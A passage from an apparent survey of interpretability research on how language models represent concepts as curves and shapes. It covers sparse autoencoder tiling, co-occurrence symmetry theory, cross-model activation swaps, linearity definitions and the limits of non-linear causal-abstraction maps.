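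Following a curved path does not by itself make steering better. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested seven models on four sets of concepts and found that probes work about as well when all activations have the same length, which seems to favour rotating activations over adding to them. But large rotations that kept the length exactly the same could make the models' predictions much worse. Such rotations move activations along an arc on a sphere, which isn't necessarily the curve on which the model's own activations lie.

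Later layers may also correct small deviations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes regions of activation space that the layers pull nearby activations back towards. Moving activations from one such region to another switched between English and Chinese better than adding a vector of fixed strength did. If this correction is common, landing slightly off the curve does no harm, and the region where the activation ends up matters more.

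### How a dictionary covers a circle

Steering along a curve requires finding it first. Sparse autoencoders are the obvious tool for this because they need no labels, but each entry in their dictionaries is a single direction.

As with the weekdays, the sparsity penalty leads an autoencoder to cover a circle with many vectors, one for each short arc. Researchers call this tiling. The error shrinks as the number of vectors grows. The table shows the average share of the squared length that the best single vector misses when the vectors are evenly spaced.

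| Vectors around the circle | Missed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 36 | 0.3% |

A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries can easily include 12 or 36 vectors for each circle. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ten features that track character count tile a curve in the same way.

Tiling preserves the circle but makes it hard to recognise. Someone who inspects one entry sees a detector for part of the range, with no sign that the other entries belong with it. Steering with that entry pushes the activation along a straight line and off the circle. The dictionary is also somewhat arbitrary, because rotating all 12 vectors by 10 degrees gives an equally good set. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this is one reason autoencoders trained twice on the same model learn different features.

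### Captured, shattered or diluted

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. An autoencoder captures a shape if a small, fixed group of entries can rebuild every point on it, with no more entries than there are dimensions in the flat space around the shape. It shatters the shape if different entries cover nearly separate pieces. Dilution falls between the two, when many entries overlap and no small group can rebuild the whole shape.

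They prove that, for an idealised method of choosing the active entries, accurate reconstruction guarantees capture under certain conditions. These include that k entries span the k-dimensional space around the shape, and that every pair of dictionary vectors has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle the limit is ⅓, but neighbouring vectors in a ring of 12 have a similarity of 0.87, so the guarantee doesn't apply once a dictionary has tiled the circle.

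To see all three outcomes, the researchers built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and trained autoencoders that allowed a fixed number of active entries per point. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active entries. The shapes shattered with fewer and became diluted with many more.

The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 65,536 entries, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known shape, they picked the most useful entries one at a time and checked how well the group rebuilt it. The fit kept improving as they added entries well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the real autoencoders dilute their shapes. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some entries that respond to the last digit,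 and so become active every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. A researcher who looked at only one of these entries would miss that the model arranges the years on a curve.

Bassi and Tomar found that tiling depends on the concept. They ranked the features of existing autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models by how much their activity varied with a quantity, and kept the top 20. A feature counted as selective if its peak activity was more than three times its average. The table gives the number of selective features at the best of four layers.

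| Quantity | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 | 9 |
| Indentation | 7 | 8 |
| Table row | 8 | 10 |
| Size of a number | 12 | 10 |

Features for bracket depth include one for depth 0, one that rises with depth and one that peaks at the greatest depth. For the size of numbers, the selective features follow no order, and none rises or falls steadily. The erratic responses suggest that these autoencoders failed to find an orderly scale. The lack of steady features doesn't show this by itself, because a feature that covers the middle of a range has to rise and then fall even on an orderly scale.

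Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three main directions for each quantity with those from a token that had a different value. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the indentation probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while replacing random directions had no effect. But a probe given another token's value can be expected to output that value, so the test shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it.

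### Putting the pieces back together

If an autoencoder scatters a curve over many entries, a second step can group them again. Engels and colleagues grouped entries whose vectors point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of activity instead. They set s_i to 1 if entry i is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

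p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i), with the first sum over pairs i < j

h_i accounts for how often an entry is active, and J_ij for the direct link between two entries. If entries capture a shape together, they are active together and J_ij is positive. J_ij is negative if they cover separate pieces of it, because one being active makes the other unlikely. Strong links of either sign therefore suggest that two entries belong to the same shape.

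The researchers compared five ways of grouping entries, using colours, days and temperatures as test concepts. The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one entry is active when another is, separated the three concepts most clearly, while similarity of direction failed. However, the test used only three entries per concept. Engels and colleagues' method relies on chains of similar neighbours, and three entries from different parts of a circle don't form a chain. The comparison shows that direction alone is unreliable for isolated pairs, but it is a harsh test of their method, which did find the weekday circle.

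When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method found groups of entries for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which represents uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard grouping entries after the fact as a workaround, because entries that respond to several concepts make the links between entries less clear.

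Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, change the dictionary so that each entry is a block of several directions. The autoencoder uses only a few blocks for each activation but can combine the directions within each of those blocks in any amounts, including negative ones. A circle then needs only one block of two directions. On artificial sums of known shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for the entries of an ordinary autoencoder. This was an easy test because the data matched the method's assumptions. Fel and colleagues also found curves and surfaces in vision models, where most concepts took up two to four dimensions, but they did not apply the method to a language model.

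### Finding a curve with labels

If researchers can label the values of a concept, they don't need a dictionary. An ordinary linear probe for release dates looks for a direction along which activations increase with the year. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the data choose what the probe should predict. For activations x_i with labels z_i, his method finds a function f, a direction w and a number b that minimise

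Σ (f(z_i) − w · x_i − b)²

plus penalties on long w and on functions that bend sharply. The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, or f = 0 would win. The method then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. On a circle, the first two would be a cosine and a sine. Finally, a regression finds the direction u_k in which each function moves the activations, and the curve is

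φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. He fitted the curves on half of each set and tested them on the other half. The first function for dates was almost the year, which is what an ordinary probe predicts, but further functions were also predictable. Together, the date functions roughly separated the decades, and the place functions separated many of the states.

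The method assumes that a concept is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates violate this assumption because rap songs are mostly recent, so the curve for time may include some musical style. The method also needs a lot of labelled data, possibly tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added 100 · φ(z) to the activation at the end of a title and asked the model when the work came out. He measured the total probability it gave to years within two of the target z. The effect varied a lot with the target year. It was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Unlike the steering at layer 28, this changes the model's information about the title before it has produced an answer. But Modell compared the results only with the unsteered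 model, so they don't show that following the curve works better than pushing along a single direction for "later".

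## Why these shapes arise

Language models represent the months in a circle, although nothing in a transformer's design puts them there and training rewards only good predictions of the next token. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February occur together about as often as November and December. From this regularity, the researchers derive that cyclic concepts form loops and open sequences form rippled curves, and they explain why linear probes work on both.

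### From word counts to vectors

The derivation starts with word embeddings, the older word vectors that systems such as word2vec learn only from which words occur close together. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that two words from the same short stretch of text are i and j. Karkada and colleagues compare P_ij with what chance would give:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

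The value is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −0.67 if half as often. It is close to the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), but it stays between −2 and 2.

In earlier work, Karkada and others had shown that training word2vec roughly amounts to finding vectors w that minimise

Σ (w_i · w_j − M_ij)²

over all pairs of words. The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. With d dimensions available, training keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Word i's coordinate along each one is √λ times the eigenvector's entry for that word. To predict the shape that a set of words will form, it is therefore enough to know the leading eigenvectors of a table of counts.

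### Four seasons

The theory assumes translation symmetry, which means that M_ij depends only on the distance between the two words on some underlying scale:

M_ij = C(distance between x_i and x_j)

where x_i is the position of word i, such as a month's place in the year. Suppose the four seasons have these values:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
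| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With enough dimensions, these numbers are the dot products between the four embeddings. Every row averages 0.5, so subtracting the mean embedding lowers every dot product by 0.5. Each season then has a dot product of 0.5 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −0.5 with the opposite season. Four points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 0.707 have these dot products, since 0.707² is 0.5 and the cosines of 0, 90 and 180 degrees are 1, 0 and −1. Dot products determine a set of points except for rotations and reflections, so the seasons must lie on such a circle.

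A small change to the table adds a ripple to the circle. If opposite seasons have a similarity of 0.2 instead of 0, the four points still lie on a circle when seen from above, now with a radius of 0.63, but winter and summer are 0.22 above the plane and spring and autumn are 0.22 below it. The points now form a saddle, like a Pringle crisp. The months form the same shape in real models.

Waves appear for any number of words around a loop. Number the words in order and multiply M by a wave whose entry for word j is cos(kj). The result for word i is a sum over all gaps d:

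Σ C(d) cos(k(i + d)) = cos(ki) · Σ C(d) cos(kd)

The sine terms cancel because C is the same for a gap of d forwards and backwards. Since the matrix has only stretched the wave, the wave is an eigenvector, and the sum on the right is its eigenvalue. The same holds for sines. If n words lie at angles θ_i around the loop, their centred embeddings are therefore

w_i = √(2/n) · (√λ₁ cos θ_i, √λ₁ sin θ_i, √λ₂ cos 2θ_i, √λ₂ sin 2θ_i, …)

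In the text that Karkada and colleagues measured, the co-occurrence of two months falls roughly exponentially as the gap between them grows. This gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues. The months therefore form a circle in the first two principal components, and later components add ripples.

Years don't wrap around, so the ends of the sequence affect the calculation and the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The result is an open curve with ripples. An earlier argument derived ripples from the need to fit a narrow peak of similarity into a few dimensions. In that argument, the similarity pattern came from what researchers thought would be useful, while here it comes from the text.

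The waves also explain why a probe can read a date from a curve. If co-occurrence extends over long periods, the slowest wave for an open sequence makes about half a cycle from end to end. Half a cycle of a sine wave, from its lowest point to its highest, is nearly straight, so it explains 98.6% of the variance in position. Faster waves correct the remaining error. Karkada and colleagues prove that for concepts on a loop, the squared error of the best linear probe falls at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of principal components it uses. On a two-dimensional map, the bound falls more slowly, as 1/√r.

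### Do real models match?

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia. They fitted the exponential curve to the word counts, not to the embeddings, and then compared the shapes it predicted with the actual ones. As predicted, the months formed a loop and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so much text about those years that they break the symmetry.

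The activations of Gemma 2 2B form similar shapes for months and years. For the 48 contiguous US states, which are unevenly spaced, Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance on the map. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country. Gemma's leading components do too, excluding the first, which mostly separates one-word from two-word names.

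The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes. A likely reason is that it assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, while about half of the eigenvalues for real text are negative.

### Taking the months apart

The months can form a circle even without information about how often pairs of months occur together. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, as if no month were more likely to appear near one month than near another. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products nearly matched the original co-occurrence values.

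Other words preserve the circle of months. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. January and December end up close together because they occur with the same seasonal words, even if they never occur with each other. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover their order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

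The limited number of dimensions also matters. The embeddings could reproduce the zeros if they had as many dimensions as there are words, but with only 1,000, training keeps the strongest patterns in the whole table, and the removed entries make up just 144 of 625 million. No entry of M is larger than 2, so removing a 12 × 12 block can change an eigenvalue by at most 24. The leading seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so this change is negligible in a large enough vocabulary.

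The result makes the theory more plausible for large models, where no single kind of sentence is likely to be essential. It also makes the theory harder to test, because removing the obvious evidence from the training text may have no effect. The test used word embeddings, and nobody retrained Gemma on text without the months.

### Bach's chords and the night sky

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from one kind of symmetry, moving every month forward by the same amount, to any finite group and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. A group is a set of changes that can be combined and undone. If applying any of a group's changes to all the words at once leaves co-occurrence the same, the embeddings consist of that group's equivalent of sine and cosine waves (its irreducible representations).

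One musical example uses 371 chorales by Bach and the 24 major and minor chords. Transposing a piece shifts it up or down in pitch, and inverting it turns major chords into minor ones. A model that assumes neither change affects how often chords occur together explains 82% of the variation in co-occurrence with 19 free parameters. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The theory then predicts that the chords form the circle of fifths in the leading plane, an arrangement musicians have long used. The chord embeddings match this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

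Storan and colleagues point out that this match follows almost automatically once the counts have the symmetry. A more informative result is that the same circle appears, with a similarity of 0.91, in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

Their third example explains a discovery from a few months earlier. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X was one of 188 objects (85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters). For each object, they fitted a linear map from the first eight principal components to sky positions using only the other 187, then used the map to predict that object's position.

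In all but one model, the best layers explained 65% to 85% of the variance in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with a typical constellation's radius of 10 to 15 degrees. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the objects visibly form a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tested for a flat chart of the sky and for a three-dimensional map with the stars' real distances, and found no good evidence of either.

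The model may not normally use the sphere. It nearly vanished from the first eight components when the prompts were about other properties, such as an object's age. A model can also give accurate positions without an easily readable sphere. The only one of the seven models that lacked one, gpt-oss-120b, still placed more than 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked for their coordinates. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence explains the shape, but left the question open.

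If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the waves should be spherical harmonics. The three slowest are the x, y and z coordinates of a point on a sphere. Five faster ones come next, then seven more, which add ripples to the sphere. Storan and colleagues found these groups in the predicted order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the best three-dimensional view of the activations matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. For the faster group of five, the similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects.

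The evidence that the sphere comes from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues couldn't examine Mistral's training data, so they checked whether objects close together in the sky also tend to occur together in the text of 24 astronomy books. Four books passed, and embeddings built from them had a similarity of 0.55 to the sky, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they chose these books because the text already had much of the pattern they were looking for, and about one book in 24 would pass by chance at their significance threshold. They estimate that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's, and a large model's training data could easily include that much.

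### Distance along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) start from the concept rather than the text. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days separating them. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, that the direction changes continuously with the value, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between them.

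From this they prove that distance along the curve in activation space is proportional to distance between the values. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If dates one week apart have a cosine similarity of 0.98, their vectors are √0.04, or 0.2, apart. Ten weeks is ten such steps, so it covers a length of about 2 along the curve, however the curve bends. In general, values a distance D apart are √(−2g′(0)) · D apart along the curve, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero.

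The prediction held for dates in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two kinds of distance. Support was weak for colours. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in nearly perfect order, but the distances did not match the prediction because the curve spaced recent years farther apart. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, the correlation rose to 0.99. On that scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is almost six times the gap between 1900 and 1901.

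GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the model may represent years by how long ago they were. But the researchers chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, and many curves can fit if the choice of distance is flexible enough. The scale also departs from the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume, because a ten-year gap is no longer the same distance everywhere. Their theory could accommodate this by treating the logarithm as the underlying scale.

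Modell and colleagues assume that similarity depends on distance, and Karkada and colleagues explain where that dependence could come from. The two theories don't fit together perfectly when co-occurrence falls exponentially. Similarity then drops in proportion to distance rather than squared distance, so the curve's measured length grows without limit as the measuring steps get smaller. This problem disappears if the embedding keeps only a limited number of waves, because the curve is then smooth.

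### One model using another's states

If shapes come from the data, models trained separately on similar text should share them. In the co-occurrence theory, training fits only the dot products between word vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves those products unchanged, so two models with the same co-occurrence counts could end up with rotated copies of the same geometry.

Under the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images. But similar geometry doesn't show that one model can use another's activations. Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested this directly in *Plato's Key*, a November 2026 post from a Stanford laboratory.

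They gave one model (the recipient) the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation at "Germany" with another model's activation at "France". Before the swap, they mapped the donor's activation z_A to

z_B = μ_B + s R (z_A − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average activations, R is a rotation (with reflections allowed) and s is a single scale factor. If the recipient then answers "Paris", the swap has worked. They fitted R and s on fewer than 5,000 facts for each pair of models and tested them on facts about other subjects.

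Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, the swap produced the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases. Inserting the recipient's own activation for "France" worked in 55%, so the rotated activation was about three quarters as effective. Random and shuffled rotations never worked in more than 2.2% of cases. More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation, and a small neural network trained for the purpose did better in one pair and worse in eleven.

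Chaining two rotations to go from one model to another through a third kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy, as expected if all the models share one geometry. The shared structure also does not depend on the models having the same developer. Median accuracy was 43% for the nine same-developer pairs and 40% for the other eleven.

The test used only short factual prompts, models with at most 27 billion parameters, and facts that both models could already recall. For each pair, Cheng and colleagues also chose the layers that worked best on a separate set of facts. The 41% is a share of the success rate with a model's own activation, which is itself only a little over half. The models probably learned from much of the same web text, so any convergence could reflect that shared text rather than reality.

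*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* provides evidence from models with less in common. It uses the Jacobian lens to find the directions that make a model more likely to output each word, then compares these directions across models. Between language models, a rotation fitted on some words and tested on others kept 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. The theory doesn't guarantee that a rotation will work this well, because training can also allow changes of coordinates that distort angles.

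The rotations also worked between text and images. The researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures. Adding it to the activations for a photo of a dog made the model report an elephant. That model had learned from images paired with text, but Llama's rotated directions also steered image classifiers that had never seen text, and the classifiers' directions steered Llama. Word counts alone can't explain this, since a photograph contains no words. A common cause could be that animals that look alike also appear in similar sentences.

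### Translations in the middle layers

For artificial languages, *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives where in a network shared geometry should appear, which co-occurrence does not explain. A set of rules builds each sentence as a tree, from an abstract symbol at the top down to the tokens. Two languages share the upper rules but have different lower ones, much as a sentence and its translation have the same meaning but use different words.

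The best way to predict the next token is to work up the tree from the tokens seen so far to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next token. The two languages share only the top of the tree, so representations of translated sentences should be most alike halfway through the calculation. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in transformers they trained on these languages, including separate models that had each learned only one language. In pretrained language models, the similarity also peaks in the middle layers.

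Doshi and colleagues call two sets of points similar if they have the same neighbours, and aligned if they also use the same directions. In their experiments, a model aligned its two languages only if it was trained on enough sentences that mixed them. When alignment is missing, a rotation can provide it, as in the swaps between models.

The theory also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on artificial data. A linear map can predict part of each layer's representation from the previous layer's. Subtracting that part should leave what the layer newly computed, which should be mostly abstract content in the middle of the network. As predicted, the subtraction made the representations of translations more similar, both in the small transformers and in pretrained models.

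### What word counts leave out

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in number representations also come from the text, but a model can have them without representing the last digit in a usable form. To find out what else is needed, Fu and colleagues altered the training text of transformers with 300 million parameters, a test missing from the work on months. They measured how well a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from its token embedding, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

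| Model | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Unchanged | 85 |
| Transformer | At most one number per passage | 45 |
| Transformer | Numbers moved to unrelated passages | 29 |
| Transformer | Every number redrawn at random | About 0 |
| word2vec | Unchanged | 29 |
| LSTM | Unchanged | About 0 |

All six had the spikes, even when no number had any connection to its context. A usable last digit requires such connections, and it also depends on the network and how it is trained. The transformer did far better than word2vec on the same text, and adding residual connections to the LSTM raised its score. Changing the training algorithm changed the transformer's score from 85 to 72.

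The task also affects which shapes arise. In models trained only on addition, the periods followed the number system, with 2, 5 and 10 in base 10 and 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. When every number was a single token, the shape varied with the random starting weights. The statistics of ordinary text are therefore only one possible source of the circles that Llama uses to add.

Counts also don't determine whether the points between words, such as Monday and Tuesday, mean anything. Seven weekdays with the right similarities form a heptagon, but a theory based on seven words is compatible with both the seven separate states that Gupta and colleagues found and a continuous ring.

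The account also did not cover hierarchies, as Karkada and colleagues acknowledged. A later paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), extends it to them by connecting the eigenvalues of the co-occurrence matrix to coarse and fine distinctions between concepts, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026).

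The largest gap in the co-occurrence explanation is context, because word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For example, the embedding of "May" lies off the circle of months because the word is also a common verb. In Gemma, it stays off the circle in every layer when the prompt is just "May", but moves towards its proper place layer by layer when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". Co-occurrence describes where "May" should end up, but not how the layers move it there. *Attention Mean Fields* addresses part of this by studying how attention changes representations on average. That average effect correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why deep models' representations reflect word counts so clearly.

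Some quantities have no words whose co-occurrence could be counted. Examples include a running estimate of an average, a grid that exists only in one prompt, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's position in a line of text, which the model has to work out again for each line. For the grid, Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model may collect co-occurrence statistics within the prompt itself. That could extend their theory to words in a new arrangement, but not to a character count, because the model has to add up lengths before it has a position to represent.

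## Directions, curves or neurons as the unit of description

There are at least three ways to describe how Llama 3.1 8B represents the months. The representations form a circle. A sparse autoencoder would cover that circle with a set of separate directions. When the model adds to a month, 28 neurons in one layer do most of the computation. All three descriptions can be true of the same activations, so the dispute is over which one best predicts the model's behaviour with the fewest parts, though some of it is about terminology.

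### What "linear" means

Chris Olah, an author of the 2022 paper that popularised the linear representation hypothesis, later decided that its definition ran two claims together. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim has two conditions:

- Composition is addition. The vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors.
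- Intensity is scaling. A stronger feature has the same vector, only longer.

A circular feature can be described both as a curve and in terms of directions. A weekday can be represented by the point r(cos t, sin t), where t gives the day and r gives the strength of the feature. The weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found comes close to this form, because its radius grows with the feature's strength. The circle lies in a plane, and each point on it is a vector that adds to everything else in the residual stream. Each day is a ray from the origin and behaves just like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so probes and steering vectors still work for a single day, such as Monday.

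The scaling condition excludes some shapes, including a straight line through the origin. If a model stored each number n at n · u, where u is a fixed vector, doubling the activation for 2 would give the activation for 4, so length would encode the number's value instead of the feature's strength. The points (1, n) satisfy the condition because each has its own direction.

Olah considers the second claim, that features add and scale, much deeper than the first. If it holds, researchers can follow each feature through a weight matrix separately, whether the feature has one dimension or five. He writes that it would be "back to the drawing board" if the claim turned out to be false.

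One objection is that this reading makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Lee and colleagues list the circles for days and months as counterexamples to the strong form, but under Olah's definition they don't count as counterexamples. Olah also accepts that researchers can probably rewrite any multi-dimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones. With that much freedom, nearly every shape found so far counts as linear. Lee and colleagues add that, under any definition, evidence about one model may not hold for the next. New language models keep replacing old ones, whereas physicists test their hypotheses on one universe.

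Olah suggests a test for whether a circle is more than a collection of rays. If the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the representation is probably continuous. By that test, the weekdays in Llama look like seven rays, since Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees. Olah says he isn't at all confident that his definitions will last.

### Codes in layers, like an onion

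Refuting the hypothesis in Olah's sense requires a network in which a vector's length changes what it means. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found one, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector as its memory. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order.

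The largest networks keep a separate subspace for each position in the sequence, while the smallest store all positions in the same directions but at different sizes. Suppose the tokens a, b and c have perpendicular vectors of length one, and a small network multiplies the first token's vector by 1, the second's by ½ and the third's by ¼. It then stores "b c a" as (¼, 1, ½). To read the sequence back, it takes the largest entry, which gives b, subtracts b's vector, and takes the largest entry of what remains, which gives c. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion, because the network can only reach a layer after removing the ones outside it.

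In this example, no linear probe can detect whether c is in second place. The sequences "a c a", "c a a" and "c c a" become (1¼, 0, ½), (¾, 0, 1) and (¼, 0, 1½), which are evenly spaced on a straight line. The middle point is "c a a", the only one of the three without c in second place. Any linear probe that is above its threshold at the two outer points is also above it at the middle one, so it misclassifies "c a a".

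The onion representation meets the first of Olah's conditions, because its memory is still a sum of token vectors. It does not meet the second, because doubling the vector for "c in second place" turns it into "c in first place" instead of strengthening the same feature.

To find out which code each network uses, the researchers tried to change chosen tokens in the memory and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The table gives the success rate by network width.

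| Code assumed | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The networks of width 48 and 64 repeat 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, so they must store the tokens, and only the onion representation explains how. It also fits the behavior of their gates, which control how much of each new token enters the memory. In a small network, all the gates close gradually and together as the sequence goes on, whereas in the largest one, separate groups of gates close abruptly at different positions.

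The onion edit's success alone would be weak evidence because, as the last row shows, the edit also works on the wide networks, which do have a subspace for each position. It apparently works there because it is flexible enough to imitate their gates. The failure of the other two edits in the small networks is stronger evidence. To check that their search for subspaces wasn't at fault, Csordás and colleagues ran it on small networks that don't receive their own output as input, and it succeeded.

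An onion code saves space in a small network. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to fit into 64 dimensions, but an onion code needs only 30 directions. Large language models also have many more features than dimensions, so Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could arise in transformers, but they didn't test any transformers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and stores non-linearly.

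Transformers have less need for an onion representation than GRUs do, which is a reason to doubt that they use one. An attention head can look up the second token directly, whereas a GRU has to store the whole sequence in one vector. Onions also only suit information that the network needs in a fixed order. Normalisation doesn't rule them out, because it fixes the length of the whole vector but leaves the ratios between magnitudes such as 1, ½ and ¼ unchanged.

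### If the map can be anything

Researchers could try to find such codes by searching with a powerful non-linear function instead of assuming linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with this approach. The paper studies causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as a starting month and an offset, and trains an invertible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites each activation in new coordinates. Certain coordinates stand for each variable. The researcher replaces these coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back into an activation, and lets the network finish running. The map succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

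If the map is a rotation, this is the familiar search for a subspace. If it can be any invertible function, Sutter and colleagues prove that every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs give the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
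- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition is the injectivity that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for idealised transformers. Different inputs produce different activations, so the map can identify each input from its activation. The third condition guarantees that some activation produces the output the algorithm specifies after a swap, and the map only has to send the swapped coordinates to that activation. This works because the map has the rest of the network's response to every activation built into it in advance, which Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting.

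The theorem shows that such a map exists, and experiments then tested whether training could find one. The task was to complete sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, a non-linear map scored 100%. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. So the fifth condition isn't needed in practice.

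The best reply comes from the same study, where a map trained on one set of names failed on another. A map that had found a real variable for word order should work for any names. But the maps in the main experiment had worked on new sentences, so an ordinary held-out set is too easy a test.

Another reply is to use only linear maps. Their scores approached 100% only in the fully trained model and rose roughly with the model's accuracy, as they should if they detect something real. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests they too can learn part of the task.

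*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can combine two causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable the map was meant to find. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to this than more flexible linear maps, but they failed on tasks that needed that flexibility.

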